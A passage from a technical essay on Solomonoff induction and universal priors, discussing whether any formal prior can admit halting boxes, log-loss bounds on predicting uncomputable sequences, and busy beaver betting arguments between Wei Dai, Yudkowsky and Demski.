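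Dai's objection to the universal prior also still holds. He wanted a reasoner to treat a box that solves the halting problem as possible, and people can do that without being able to solve the problem themselves.

The parity would no longer hold for the person Dai imagined, who uses uncomputable physics to think uncomputable thoughts. With a halting box, this person could predict the answers to halting questions perfectly. Dai first thought that a Bayesian agent couldn't do the same, because it isn't supposed to change its prior. He then suggested that the agent could build a halting box too, and that the agent and the box together might form an extended agent with an uncomputable prior.

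The second thought seems right, at least once the device exists. Suppose a halting box answers each question shortly before another instrument reveals the correct answer. An agent that uses rescaled M receives the box's answers in its data. The rule "predict whatever the box just answered" is computable and always correct, so by the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues the agent learns to follow it. It then predicts the instrument about as well as the augmented person does. An agent with its own box would also predict the instrument better than an unaided person.

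A person and an agent with the universal prior can still differ before anyone has built the device. A person who found good evidence for uncomputable physics could conclude that the device would answer every halting question correctly, and build it for that reason. The agent gives that prediction a probability of zero. It would build the device only if its computable hypotheses predicted enough useful answers to make building it worthwhile.

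## The view that no formal prior can cover everything conceivable

If the problem with the universal prior is that it gives a halting box probability zero, a designer could switch to a prior that gives it a positive probability. Several people have worked out such priors, but each leaves out something else that people can describe. By 2009 Dai suspected that any prior anyone could define would do the same.

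### One halting box after another

The simplest way to enlarge the prior is to attach a halting box to the universal machine. The machine still reads coin flips, but its programs can query the box about whether any ordinary program stops. The resulting prior is M₁. One short program for this machine queries the box about every ordinary program in turn and prints the answers. If that program is 200 bits long, M₁'s total log loss on the box's answers never exceeds 200 bits, while M's grows without limit.

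But programs that use a halting box can also run forever, and no such program can determine which of them do. The proof is the same as for ordinary programs, since otherwise a program with a box could determine whether it would halt and then do the opposite. M₁ therefore gives probability zero to a stronger box that answers halting questions about machines with the first box. This second box could determine, for example, whether an ordinary program halts on every input. A prior M₂ built on the second box would give probability zero to a third, and so on up the arithmetical hierarchy.

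An average of all these priors, with weights of 1/2 for M, 1/4 for M₁, 1/8 for M₂ and so on, covers the box at every finite level. It still excludes a single device that answers the questions of every level. Those questions together are the statements of arithmetic, so such a device could tell whether any statement about whole numbers is true.

Hutter (2005) proved in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that no limit computable prior dominates all limit computable probability measures. M₁ dominates them all, because a machine with a halting box can calculate any limit computable quantity to any accuracy. So M₁, unlike M, is not limit computable.

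### Machines that can correct their output

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber enlarged the prior without adding a box. M can't represent Omega because its machine can't erase what it has printed, so he let the machine correct its output and counted whatever the output settles on.

One of his machines may change its output only if the new output comes later in alphabetical order, with 0 before 1. Replacing 0111 with 1000 is allowed, so a program that approaches Omega from below can print its running total and correct it as the total rises. The same machine can produce a halting box's answers by writing 0 for every program and changing the 0 to 1 if the program stops.

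Feeding this machine coin flips gives a prior that dominates M, although M doesn't dominate it. If the program for Omega is 300 bits long, the new prior loses at most 300 bits in total on Omega's digits, while M loses about one bit per digit. The new prior is also limit computable, because each of its probabilities is the difference between two quantities that a program can approach from below.

However, this prior gives a halting box positive probability under one labelling of its answers and zero under the other, though nobody would think the labels made the box any less possible. Suppose the box swaps its labels and prints 1 for "runs forever" and 0 for "stops". The machine would now have to change 1s to 0s, which it isn't allowed to do, and no other program can approach the swapped sequence from below either. A program that did so would in effect approach the original sequence from above.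 Together with the program that approaches the original from below, it would make the box's answers computable, which they are not.

Schmidhuber's most general machine removes this restriction. It can make any corrections, as long as each digit changes only finitely often. It can produce every limit computable sequence, including the box's answers under either labelling. Schmidhuber's example is a universe with simple laws plus apparent noise, in which the nth noisy event depends on whether the nth program halts. No ordinary program could print that universe's history without ever correcting it.

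Some programs for this machine never settle, and no program can identify all of them, even if it can keep revising its verdicts. The proof adapts the one for the halting problem. If some program's verdicts always ended up right, a second program could track the first's verdict on it, repeatedly flipping the first digit of its own output while the verdict was "settles" and leaving the digit alone while it was "never settles". The final verdict would then be wrong. The prior built on this machine is therefore not limit computable.

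Schmidhuber recognised that people in a universe with such noise might have no effective way to find out. He considered a much more restrictive prior the most plausible, one that gives less weight to things that take longer to compute.

There is no natural stopping point between these two machines because, as Hutter points out, no class is the largest that a limit computable prior can dominate. Every limit computable prior fails to dominate some limit computable measure, and averaging the two gives another limit computable prior that dominates both. M's class is the largest that a limit computable prior can dominate only if we limit the comparison to the standard classes Hutter considers.

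### Definitions in set theory

Dai had once proposed skipping the levels of boxes by replacing programs with definitions in the language of set theory, in which mathematicians can express nearly all of mathematics. If the language has n symbols, each definition of length l adds n^(−l) to the weight of the object it defines. With 32 symbols, a definition 200 symbols long adds 32^(−200), or 2^(−1000). No definition can be the beginning of another, since otherwise the weights could add up to more than 1.

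This prior admits the halting box at every level and the device that decides all statements of arithmetic, since each has a finite definition in set theory. But it is much further from being computable than M₁. For example, it allows the definition "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, and 1 otherwise". The continuum hypothesis is a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute, so nobody knows which number this definition adds weight to.

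In 2005 Dai realised that his set-theoretic prior also had a gap, because it gives probability zero to a device that determines whether any given statement of set theory is true. We might consider such a device extremely unlikely, but most people wouldn't call it impossible. The probability is zero because of the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own truth. If set theory had a formula that picked out exactly its true sentences, we could use Gödel's method of self-reference to write a sentence S equivalent to "S is not true", which is a contradiction.

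We can extend the language by adding the word "true" for sentences of set theory. A prior over definitions in the extended language covers Dai's device, but by the same theorem it doesn't cover a device that decides all the sentences of that language.

| Prior over | Admits, for example | Excludes, for example | Limit computable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (M) | every computable sequence | Omega's digits | yes |
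| Programs that correct their output only upwards | Omega's digits; a halting box's answers | the box's answers with 0 and 1 swapped | yes |
| Programs that correct their output freely | the swapped answers | which programs stop on every input | no |
| Programs with a halting box (M₁) | the swapped answers | which programs stop on every input | no |
| Definitions in set theory | all truths of arithmetic | all truths of set theory | no |

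### Berry's paradox

Dai's other argument doesn't depend on any particular language. It adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest whole number that cannot be described in fewer than twenty words". That phrase has thirteen words, so it seems to describe in fewer than twenty words a number that, by definition, cannot be described that briefly.

Let P be any prior over the whole numbers, and let N be a tower of 3s (3 to the power 3 to the power 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion levels high. At most N numbers can have a probability of 1/N or more, so some number must have less. Let x be the smallest such number. If P has a short definition, so does x, namely "the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 1/N". A prior that favoured everything with a short description would give x a probability far above 1/N, but P gives it less, so P isn't such a prior. Dai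 concluded that any attempt at a truly universal prior seems bound to fail.

Demski asked whether the argument needs the assumption that probability depends only on description length. Dai answered with a version that uses only dominance. Take a sequence of thresholds t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on that grows extremely fast. In his notation they are 3, then about 7.6 trillion, then N. For each n, let xₙ be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 1/tₙ. Now define a new prior P′ by

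P′(xₙ) = 1/3ⁿ, and P′(x) = c · P(x) for every other x,

where c makes the total 1. (If the same number is xₙ for several values of n, use the smallest n.) P gives x₂ a probability of less than one in 7.6 trillion, while P′ gives it at least 1/9, which is over 800 billion times more. At x₃ the ratio is at least N/27. Since the ratio has no upper limit, P doesn't dominate P′.

Dai noted that P′ may need a slightly stronger language than P does. Hutter's construction shows when the same language is enough. It divides the whole numbers into chunks, with chunk n running from 2^(n−1) to 2ⁿ − 1. A new prior Q gives probability 1/(n(n+1)) to the number in chunk n that is least likely under P. These probabilities add up to 1. Chunk 30 contains 536,870,912 numbers, so the least likely one has probability at most 1/536,870,912 under P. Q gives it 1/930, which is at least 577,000 times as much, and this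 minimum ratio keeps growing in later chunks. If P is computable, then so is Q, so no computable prior dominates all the computable ones. Giving every program in the proof a halting box shows that no limit computable prior dominates all the limit computable ones.

M is an exception, because it dominates every member of its own class. To build Q from M (in the version for whole numbers), we would have to find the least likely number in each chunk while our estimates of the probabilities were still rising. Our choice could change many times, so this Q is limit computable but not lower semicomputable, which puts it outside M's class. Dai's argument therefore shows that a prior misses something not far above its own level, but not that it must miss something at that level.

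### Whether the gap matters

Someone could reply that a description adds to a string's probability only if a program can carry it out, and M is designed this way. When P is M, x has a short description, but every program that prints x is very long, which is why M gives x so little probability.

This reply explains why M behaves as it does, but it assumes that nothing in nature can carry out the description either. The issue is easier to see if the threshold is 2^(−1000) instead of 1/N. With 1/N, the digits of x would not fit in the observable universe, but with 2^(−1000), x has at most about 1,000 binary digits, which fit on a page. Suppose aliens hand us a page and claim that their uncomputable technology has found this x. Most people would give the claim a probability far above 2^(−1000) (about one in 10^301), and so would think it likelier than M does that the page contains x. But before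 seeing the page they could not work out the digits, since no program can find x for every threshold. The argument shows a limit on what M can represent, but it doesn't give people a way to predict better than M.

Demski's first reply in the 2009 thread was that x is ill-defined. Tarski dealt with paradoxes of truth by arranging languages in levels, so that each level can define truth for the levels below it but not for itself. Demski thought that Dai's x refers to all the levels and therefore belongs to none. Dai answered that x is well-defined for any particular well-defined P, and is at most one level above P. The problem Demski had in mind arises only for a prior over everything definable at any level. Demski agreed that this leaves an easy way to refute any specific candidate. He expected any real solution to the older paradoxes of truth to solve this one too, and added that a good theory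 might remain subject to the argument but explain why that is acceptable.

One such explanation is that the limit isn't peculiar to Solomonoff induction. Tarski's theorem applies to every formal language that can express arithmetic, and Dai's construction works against every definable prior. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects M in the hope that some other fixed prior will cover everything, but a weaker one to someone who only wants a prior that admits halting boxes. Every prior must leave something out, but Schmidhuber's limit computable prior shows that it need not be the halting box. A defender of M therefore needs a separate reason to exclude halting boxes, and the best one available is still Yudkowsky's, that no computable agent could exploit the difference.

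### Whether it matters which prior a program approximates

Whatever prior we prefer in theory, we can only run a computable approximation to it. Demski asked in 2009 whether approximating a larger prior differs significantly from approximating M. To approximate Schmidhuber's most general prior, he suggested using a theorem prover. The program would add each description once it had proved that the description's output settles.

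If the predictor has to answer by a deadline that a program can calculate, the larger prior can't give it a lasting advantage over M. M dominates any such predictor Q, so if Q's program is a million bits long, Q's total log loss can never be more than about a million bits below M's. M loses about one bit for each digit of Omega, so after a billion digits Q has lost at least about 999 million bits, while the exact prior that Q approximates might have lost only 300. The advantage disappears because the time needed to find the first n digits of Omega grows faster than any computable function of n. Only a predictor that could revise each answer for as long as necessary would keep the advantage.

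The choice of prior still affects what an approximation finds early. For example, suppose a program starts at 2, keeps adding 2, and stops if it ever reaches an odd number. An approximation built on logic can prove in a few lines that the program never stops, while one that only runs programs can determine only that it hasn't stopped yet. The latter could eventually find a program that searches for proofs, but only after reaching programs of that length and running them for long enough.

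Demski himself answered that a better prior might do more than predict. It might, for instance, explicitly recognise a halting box. He developed a prior of this kind in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012). The prior generates random theories by drawing sentences of first-order logic one at a time, with short sentences more likely, and discarding any sentence that contradicts those already accepted. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it eventually appears in the theory. Provable sentences get probability 1 and refutable ones get 0.

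No program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent, so Demski also described an approximation. To estimate the probability of a sentence A, a program draws sentences until either A or its negation turns up, and then starts again. It spends t steps looking for contradictions each time it adds a sentence, and increases t with every new sample. The fraction of samples that end in A approaches A's true probability, so the prior is limit computable.

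This prior may not predict sequences very differently from one based on programs. Demski conjectured that its log loss is at most a constant multiple of the log loss of an enlarged version of M, plus a constant, and vice versa. In that version, programs may write the digits of a sequence in any order, and a program is ignored once it contradicts itself.

This prior clearly differs from M in having separate beliefs that we can inspect. Demski remarks that even isolating an individual belief is hard in a model that consists of an algorithm. "The box answers 'stops' exactly when the program stops" is a finite sentence, so it has a positive probability, and a program can estimate that probability and derive consequences from the sentence. However, accepting the sentence doesn't provide the box's answers. If the sentences accepted so far don't settle whether a program stops, the prior divides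 its probability between stopping and running forever. Demski also acknowledges that no number of confirmed instances will raise the probability of a general claim to 1.

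## What Solomonoff induction and its approximations predict about a halting box

Critics and defenders of Solomonoff induction disagree about how it would handle a halting box, and part of their disagreement is about its total log loss, which we can calculate. Suppose the box goes through a fixed list of programs, printing 1 for each program that stops and 0 for each that runs forever. No program can print the whole sequence, but M's total log loss on the first million answers is small because those answers contain far less information than a million coin flips.

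### A million answers from one short number

If we know that exactly four of eight programs stop, we can find out which four by running all eight in parallel until four have stopped. Suppose program 1 stops after 3 steps, program 4 after 12, program 3 after 50 and program 7 after 9,000. The other four must then run forever, so the answers are 10110010, where 1 means that a program stops.

In general, the first n answers follow from n and the number of those n programs that stop. That number lies between 0 and n, so it takes about log₂ n bits to write down. This is the first part of Barzdin's lemma (1968). *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) states it for any set whose members a program can list. Given n, some program of at most log₂ n + c bits determines which of the first n numbers belong to the set, where c doesn't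 depend on n.

To turn this into a log loss, take the first 2^20 programs, or 1,048,576. A program that prints all their answers has three parts:

- the code that runs the listed programs in parallel and prints the results, which takes c bits;
- the exponent 20, written as 10100 with four 0s in front to mark its length, which takes 9 bits;
- the number of programs that stop, which takes 21 bits.

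M therefore gives the answers a probability of at least 2^(−(30 + c)), and its total log loss is at most 30 + c bits. Predicting each answer with a fair coin loses 1,048,576 bits. The constant c depends on the universal machine and the language of the listed programs, but not on the length of the list.

| Number of answers | Loss of a fair coin, in bits | M's loss is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 1,024 | 18 + c |
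| 2^20 (about a million) | 1,048,576 | 30 + c |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 1,073,741,824 | 40 + c |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 1,099,511,627,776 | 52 + c |

If c were 1,000, M's average loss over the first million answers would be less than a thousandth of a bit. The AI in Dai's alien story, which attributed the box's correct answers to chance, was therefore using the wrong probability.

Rounding n up to a power of two keeps the number of bits low. Describing exactly the first n answers can take about 2 log₂ n bits, because the description may have to specify both n and the count. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets* (Kummer) proves that some sets need that many bits for infinitely many values of n. M avoids most of the extra bits because it counts every program whose output begins with the right answers, including programs that go on to print more.

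The same calculation limits M's mistakes. M makes a mistake when it rates the wrong answer at least as likely as the right one. The right answer then has a probability of at most 1/2, so M loses at least one bit. M therefore makes at most 30 + c mistakes in the first million answers. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) give a related bound. For any computable sequence with a k-bit description, the probabilities that rescaled M gives to the wrong bits add up to at most k · ln 2 (about 0.69k) plus a constant. The first 2^20 answers followed by endless 0s are a computable sequence with k = 30 + c. Someone who guessed each answer at random using these probabilities would therefore expect at most about 21 + 0.69c wrong guesses, plus that constant.

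M does this well even though it gives no weight to the hypothesis "this is a halting box". Its predictions can come from programs that run one program from the list until it stops, count the steps, then run every other program for the same number of steps and print 1 for those that stop in time. If the chosen program is the slowest on the list that ever stops, every answer is correct, and identifying that program takes only about 20 bits. In effect, M models the box as an ordinary computer with an enormous time limit. M can predict wrongly when the box prints 1 for a program that outlasts all the time limits to which M currently gives high weight.

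### Why the loss keeps growing

M's total loss on the box's answers has no upper limit. Suppose it never reached 100 bits. M would then give the first n answers a probability above 2^(−100) for every n. Fewer than 2^100 strings of length n can have a probability that high, and a program that knows n can list them as its estimates of M rise. A 100-bit number would be enough to identify the right string in the list, so the first n answers would have a description of about log₂ n bits plus a constant. Chaitin proved, as Kummer reports, that a sequence with such a description for every n is computable. The box's answers are not computable, so the loss must eventually reach 100 bits. The same argument works for any other limit.

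Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, prove a result that lets us work out how fast M's loss grows. They consider all programs in order of length, in a language suitable for defining Kolmogorov complexity. If H is the number of programs of up to k bits that stop, then any program that outputs H must be at least k bits long, minus a constant, even if it is given k. Anyone who has the box's answers for those programs can get H by counting the 1s. If M's loss on the answers were much less than k bits, the listing trick would describe them, and therefore H, in too few bits. For the million or so programs of up to 19 bits, M's loss is therefore at least 19 bits minus one constant and at most 30 bits plus another. In the long run, each doubling of the number of answers adds about one bit to the loss.

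Because its total loss is infinite, M might keep making mistakes forever, though ever more rarely. *Solomonoff induction* mentions that for any two versions of M built on different universal machines, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. But both versions rarely make mistakes on the box's answers, so they can only rarely disagree about which answer is more likely.

### Omega is as hard as coin flips

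On the first n digits of Omega, M's loss is n bits, give or take a constant. It can't be much more, because M dominates the fair coin. To see why it can't be much less, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each digit at even odds, dividing all the money between 0 and 1 in proportion to M's probabilities. After n digits x, the gambler has M(x) · 2^n dollars. (Any share that M gives to the sequence ending is lost.)

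The idea that randomness means having no winning betting system goes back to Richard von Mises in 1919. *Kolmogorov Complexity and its Applications* (Li and Vitányi, 1990) describes how Alonzo Church made it precise by allowing only computable systems for choosing when to bet. Jean Ville showed that sequences that meet this definition can still violate standard laws of probability. Per Martin-Löf proposed a stricter definition in 1965 that avoids the problem. Omega is random in Martin-Löf's sense, so the gambler's money stays below some fixed amount forever. If that amount were $1,000, M would never be more than about 10 bits ahead of a fair coin.

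M predicts the box much better than Omega, even though each can be calculated from the other, because Omega contains the same information in far fewer bits. The first 20 binary digits of Omega determine which programs of up to 20 bits halt, and there can be about two million such programs. M loses about 20 bits on the 20 digits and, constants aside, not much more on the two million answers.

M's good performance depends on a list of questions that doesn't change in response to the answers. Suppose a program adds up the running total that approaches Omega from below and stops if the total ever exceeds 1/2. Whether this program stops is a halting question, and the answer gives Omega's first binary digit. If the answer is yes, we next ask whether the total ever exceeds 3/4, and if no, whether it ever exceeds 1/4. Each answer gives the next digit and determines the next question. M's total loss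 over a million such answers would be about a million bits, which removes its advantage.

The predictor M in Solomonoff induction would predict Omega's digits no better than a coin, even if the device that calculates M printed them. Calculating M exactly would take something like a halting box, and anyone with a halting box can calculate Omega. Some people conclude that Solomonoff induction can read off Omega's digits, but M is an average over ordinary programs, and none of them can use the device.

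### What computable predictors lose

Barzdin's method of recovering a million answers from a 21-bit number is very slow, because we have to wait for the slowest program that stops. No computable function of the list's length bounds that wait. A computable predictor has to answer sooner, and the second part of the lemma shows how much worse it can do as a result.

Daylight and colleagues state the lemma as follows. There is a set whose members a program can list, but for every computable time limit t, any program that is given n and prints the first n membership answers within t(n) steps must be at least c_t · n bits long. The constant c_t is between 0 and 1 and depends on t but not on n. They remark that the first part of the lemma is easy to prove and the second part hard.

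Membership in this set is a halting question, because a program can search the set's listing for a number i and halt if it finds i. So we could ask the box a fixed list of questions whose answers have short descriptions, but none that anyone can unpack within a computable time limit.

This also limits prediction, because arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, turns a predictor whose total log loss is L bits into a description of about L bits plus the length of the predictor's program. If the predictor is computable, decoding the description takes a computable amount of time. So every computable predictor's loss on this list grows at least in proportion to n. If c_t were 0.1, a predictor with a 10,000-bit program would have a loss of at least about 90,000 bits on the first million answers. The lemma doesn't give the size of c_t for a given time limit, and c_t might be much smaller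 for a longer limit, but it is always greater than zero.

The same is true of the full list of programs in order of length if the language is what Bienvenu and colleagues call effectively optimal. This means that a program can translate any other language into it by adding at most a fixed number of bits. If translating Barzdin's hard questions adds 10 bits, the answers to the full list reveal the answer to about one hard question for every thousand programs. The loss on the full list must therefore grow in proportion to n, though perhaps a thousand times more slowly.

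Learning how often programs stop doesn't solve the problem. If 90% of them stopped, a predictor that gave every program a 90% chance of stopping would lose an average of 0.47 bits per answer. This is better than guessing by coin flip, but the total loss would still grow in proportion to n. For the languages that Bienvenu and colleagues study, the proportion of programs of up to k bits that stop never settles to a fixed value as k grows.

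On other lists, computable predictors can do much better. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) considers Turing machines with a two-symbol tape that has a left end and extends only to the right. It proves that a fast program can settle the halting problem for nearly all such machines, meaning that the proportion it leaves unsettled shrinks to zero as the number of states grows. This is possible because most of these machines soon run off the left end of the tape. A machine with many states rarely returns to an earlier state in its first few steps, so its early moves are much like a random walk that starts at the left end.

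If a predictor uses this method and flips a coin for the unsettled machines, its average loss per answer shrinks to zero. Its total loss still grows without limit because the answers are uncomputable. Bienvenu and colleagues note that the question is open for machines whose tape extends in both directions. So we have to specify how the list orders the programs to say how badly an approximation would do on a halting box.

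An approximation to M has trouble with anything that takes much longer to compute than it has time for. The box's answers are an extreme case, so a large loss on them also isn't evidence of a special difficulty with uncomputable data. For any computable time limit, Daylight and colleagues construct computable sequences whose first n bits can't be produced within the limit from a description shorter than n/4 − log₂ n bits, or about 249,980 bits when n is a million. Arithmetic coding then implies that predictors which work within a suitable time limit lose nearly that much on such a sequence, less the length of their own programs.

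### Learning to use the answers

A computable predictor that can't predict the box's answers can still learn to rely on them. In the earlier case, an instrument reveals the correct answer shortly after the box gives its answer. Suppose a predictor treats every answer from the box as a coin flip, but uses Laplace's rule of succession to estimate how often the instrument agrees with the box. Over a million pairs, it loses a million bits on the box's answers but only about 20 bits on the instrument's readings. If the instrument agreed only 90% of the time, the predictor would learn that too, and it would lose about 0.47 bits per reading, plus at most 20 bits across all the readings.

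This predictor has the right kind of hypothesis built in. Lattimore and colleagues' theorem shows that rescaled M doesn't need it built in. Their proof relied on an unpublished result and gave no rate of learning. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of that result, but they gave a separate proof that includes learning rates.

They treat the problem as one of attaching labels to inputs. In our case, an input is a program together with the box's answer, and the label is the instrument's reading. If a k-bit program that runs within a fixed computable time limit produces the correct label, then M's squared errors on the labels have a total of at most the order of

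k³ · (log k)⁴,

however the inputs arise. Each time M rates the wrong label more likely, its squared error is at least 1/4, so the number of such mistakes is finite. "Copy the box's answer" is a very short and fast rule, which makes k small. For computable patterns in general, the corresponding bound is of the order of k⁴ · 2^(2k), and Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether it can be improved to a polynomial. They also prove that no fixed bound holds for the sum of the errors without squaring, even if every label is 0.

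These results require a rule that is always right. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether M also learns rules that give only probabilities, such as the rule for an instrument that agrees with the box 90% of the time. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves that a modified predictor does. This predictor's programs can consult an oracle about the behaviour of programs with access to the same oracle. The question remains open for ordinary Solomonoff induction, although the simple predictor based on Laplace's rule handles the 90% instrument.

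### How anyone could recognise a halting box

M can learn to use the box without concluding that it is a halting box. A reasoner whose prior does allow for halting boxes could reach that conclusion, but a long record of correct answers would be weaker evidence for it than we might expect.

If the box is a true halting box, the correct answers have probability 1. M's hypotheses together give them probability 2^(−L), where L is M's total log loss in bits. By Bayes' rule, seeing these answers multiplies the odds of a true halting box, compared with all of M's hypotheses together, by 2^L, which is L bits of evidence. The better M predicts the answers, the weaker their evidence for a true halting box over an ordinary computer with an enormous time limit.

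A box that answers one question an hour from a fixed list would provide at most 22 + c bits of evidence in its first year. The next three bits would take roughly one, two and four more years. Questions that reveal Omega's digits would provide evidence much faster, since 40 of them would multiply the odds by about a trillion, to within a constant factor. But only a reasoner who knew that the answers were correct could use this evidence, and people can't calculate Omega's digits to check.

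Running a program can never confirm the answer "runs forever", and this limit on what people can check favours computable rivals. Suppose the box has labelled 600,000 of a million programs as stopping and, after a long wait, all 600,000 have stopped. The other 400,000 answers could still be wrong. If we had a reliable source for the total number that stop, that one 21-bit number would confirm all 400,000 at once, but we could not check the source.

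We can test the box much harder by proving that programs stop than by waiting for them to stop. Suppose we suspect that the box runs each program for T steps and outputs "runs forever" if the program hasn't stopped. We can ask the box about a program that counts to T + 1 and then stops. This program is short if T has a short description, and we know without running it that it stops. The test can expose any time limit below the largest number we can define, including limits far longer than the lifetime of the universe.

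A more sophisticated fake might output "stops" only if it finds a proof of at most L symbols, in some formal system S, that the program stops, and otherwise output "runs forever". We can write a program R that searches all proofs of up to L symbols in S for a proof that R itself stops. R loops forever if it finds one, and otherwise it stops. If S proves only true statements about which programs stop, R finds no such proof, because finding one would make R loop and the proved statement false. So R stops, and the fake wrongly outputs "runs forever". However, we have to trust S to count this as an error.

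Tests like these can rule out any particular fake whose limits we can describe, but a fake with higher limits would pass all of them. They could justify great confidence that the box outperforms every computer and mathematician on Earth. The claim that it answers every halting question correctly needs other support.

One source could be a physical theory that explains how the box works, such as the theory behind the two computers in curved spacetime. If the theory had passed many other tests and implied, without any arbitrary time limit, that the box answers every halting question, a reasonable person could believe the claim mainly because of the theory. The box's record would then mostly show whether its makers had built it properly.

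## Whether reasoning about uncomputable quantities can win bets

A person and Solomonoff induction could predict a sequence equally well and still win different amounts by betting on it, depending on the form of the bet. Suppose two gamblers start with a dollar each and divide all their money between 0 and 1 before every bit, at even odds. The LessWrong post *Does Solomonoff always win* points out that this is equivalent to the log-loss game. If the first gambler follows Solomonoff induction's probabilities and the second follows a program with a 20-bit description, the second can never be more than about a million times richer than the first, whatever the sequence. This protection can disappear when a player has to put a whole stake on one outcome. Dai used bets of that kind to argue against Yudkowsky in June 2009.

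### An adversary that knows the prediction

Dai began with the adversary that always picks the bit to which M assigns the lower probability. If a right guess wins a dollar and a wrong one loses a dollar, a player who follows M has lost $1,000 after 1,000 rounds. The total winnings of a player who always guesses 0 and another who always guesses 1 add up to zero, so at least one of them has no net loss.

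M's log loss stays close to that of giving each outcome a 50% chance. But if M has to bet a dollar on the outcome it considers more likely, it can lose the whole dollar even when its probabilities differ by only one part in a billion. Yudkowsky pointed out that an environment can make any decision procedure choose wrongly. If someone who knows your procedure arranges ladies and tigers behind doors so that you always choose the wrong door, "always choose the door on the right" will probably do better than you.

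A commenter on *Does Solomonoff always win* suggested letting the player randomise. The player chooses among strategies at random, favouring those that have earned more so far. The adversary may know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. With a million strategies and payoffs between 0 and 1, a standard version of this method is expected to earn at most about 2,600 less than the best strategy over a million rounds, or less than 0.003 per round.

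The commenter's claim that the shortfall stays below a constant is too strong. If the bits are fair coin flips, every player of the dollar game breaks even on average. But after 10,000 rounds, the luckier of "always guess 0" and "always guess 1" is ahead by about $80 on average, and this lead grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

Randomising also fails when a single choice has permanent consequences. In another commenter's game, the player picks 1 or −1 once, the environment then picks 1 or −1, and the player receives the product of the two numbers in every later round. An environment that knows the player's probabilities can keep the expected reward at or below zero forever, although one of the two choices would have earned 1 per round.

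Yudkowsky considered such environments contrived, but according to the post, calling them rare requires a prior over uncomputable worlds, which nobody has. In a computable world, no adversary can calculate M's predictions exactly, and Hutter's bound on decisions applies. A computable approximation to M is more vulnerable because, by Putnam's argument, an ordinary program can be its adversary.

### Comparing bets without calculating their value

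Dai accepted the bound on log loss, but only for predictors that state their probabilities in a computable form. He imagined a person who believes that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), when a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). Nobody can calculate the expected payoff, BB(101)/BB(100), but it is certainly above 1. Adding a state to the 100-state machine that runs longest before stopping can make it run one step longer, so BB(101) is larger than BB(100). If the alternative bet is worth at most 1, the person should bet on 0.

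Yudkowsky replied that M already contains every consistent, computable mixture of probabilities, and asked whether Dai wanted to add inconsistent ones. Demski suggested that "incompletely specified" was a better description than "inconsistent". A distribution defined with the busy beaver function has exact values, but any given system of logic can prove only some facts about them. Demski found it hard to see how such a distribution could guide action when the utilities were unknown.

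Dai answered that an agent may be able to prove that option A has a higher expected utility than option B without computing either value. He acknowledged that in other cases the agent will be unable to prove that either option is better, and that he had no theory of what it should do then.

### The busy beaver betting game

Yudkowsky had asked for a more natural example than an adversary, and Dai gave one the next day. His example is a sequence of BB(1) 1s and a 0, then BB(2) 1s and a 0, then BB(4) 1s and a 0, with the number of states doubling each time. In each round the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays 1/2^100 whatever the bit is.

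| Rounds | Bits | "Always bet 0" earns | "Always bet 1" earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | one 1, then 0 | 1 | 2/2^100 |
| 3 to 9 | six 1s, then 0 | 1 | 7/2^100 |
| 10 to 117 | 107 1s, then 0 | 1 | 108/2^100 |
| 118 to BB(8) + 118 | BB(8) 1s, then 0 | 1 | (BB(8) + 1)/2^100 |

A person who knows the definition can bet on 0 in rounds 2, 9 and 117, and on 1 in every later round. BB(8) is larger than BB(6), which is far larger than 2^100, and later runs are longer still. So "always bet 1" earns more than "always bet 0" in every run from the fourth on, and it is ahead overall after about 3 × 2^100 rounds, or 4 × 10^30. The person can prove all this without knowing when the next 0 will come.

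A bettor using M will bet on 0 whenever M gives it a probability above 2^(−100). The probability that a run ends after exactly i 1s is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the number of bits needed to describe i given the earlier runs. The bettor therefore bets on 0 when the number of 1s so far is easy to describe. After the run of 107, for instance, the bettor may bet on 0 when the new run reaches 214 (twice 107), 215, or 34,351 (three times 107 squared, plus 4). Each of these bets loses 2^(−100) compared with betting on 1. When the 0 comes in a very long run, its position is too complex for the bettor to expect it.

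These losses are small. M's probability for the whole run of 1s is the product of its probabilities for each 1, so its probabilities for 0 over the run add up to at most −ln of that product. Each losing bet costs 2^(−100), which is less than the probability M gave to 0 in that round, so the total loss has the same limit. If M starts the run with a probability of 1/1,000 that the 1s will continue forever, the bettor loses at most ln 1,000, or about 7, over the run.

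The limit on the loss in each run rises slowly, because "print 1s forever after the jth 0" takes about log₂ j extra bits to describe, plus smaller terms. After n runs, the total loss is therefore at most on the order of n log n, while the number of rounds exceeds BB(2^(n−1)). As a function of the number of rounds, the total loss grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function.

Dai claimed that the total loss is nevertheless infinite, but his argument has a gap. The rule "when a run is exactly twice as long as the last one, the next bit is 1" is computable and correct in every long run. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that M's squared errors on bits fixed by such a rule have a finite sum. Every losing bet adds more than 2^(−200) to that sum, so the bettor can make only finitely many losing bets in this rule's rounds. The same is true of each of Dai's other examples. The loss would be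 infinite only if the bettor kept finding new rounds that no single computable rule picks out. This may well happen, but Dai did not prove it.

He also called "always bet 1" better than any other computable strategy. This is slightly wrong, because a program with the value of BB(8) written into it could win almost 1 more. But no program can gain without limit. To profit from a run, it must find the 0 within about 2^100 attempts. If it did, the length of the run could be computed from the earlier runs, the program, and the number of the successful attempt, which takes only about 100 bits to write down. Later runs contain far more new information than that.

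### A slower sequence and a slower bet

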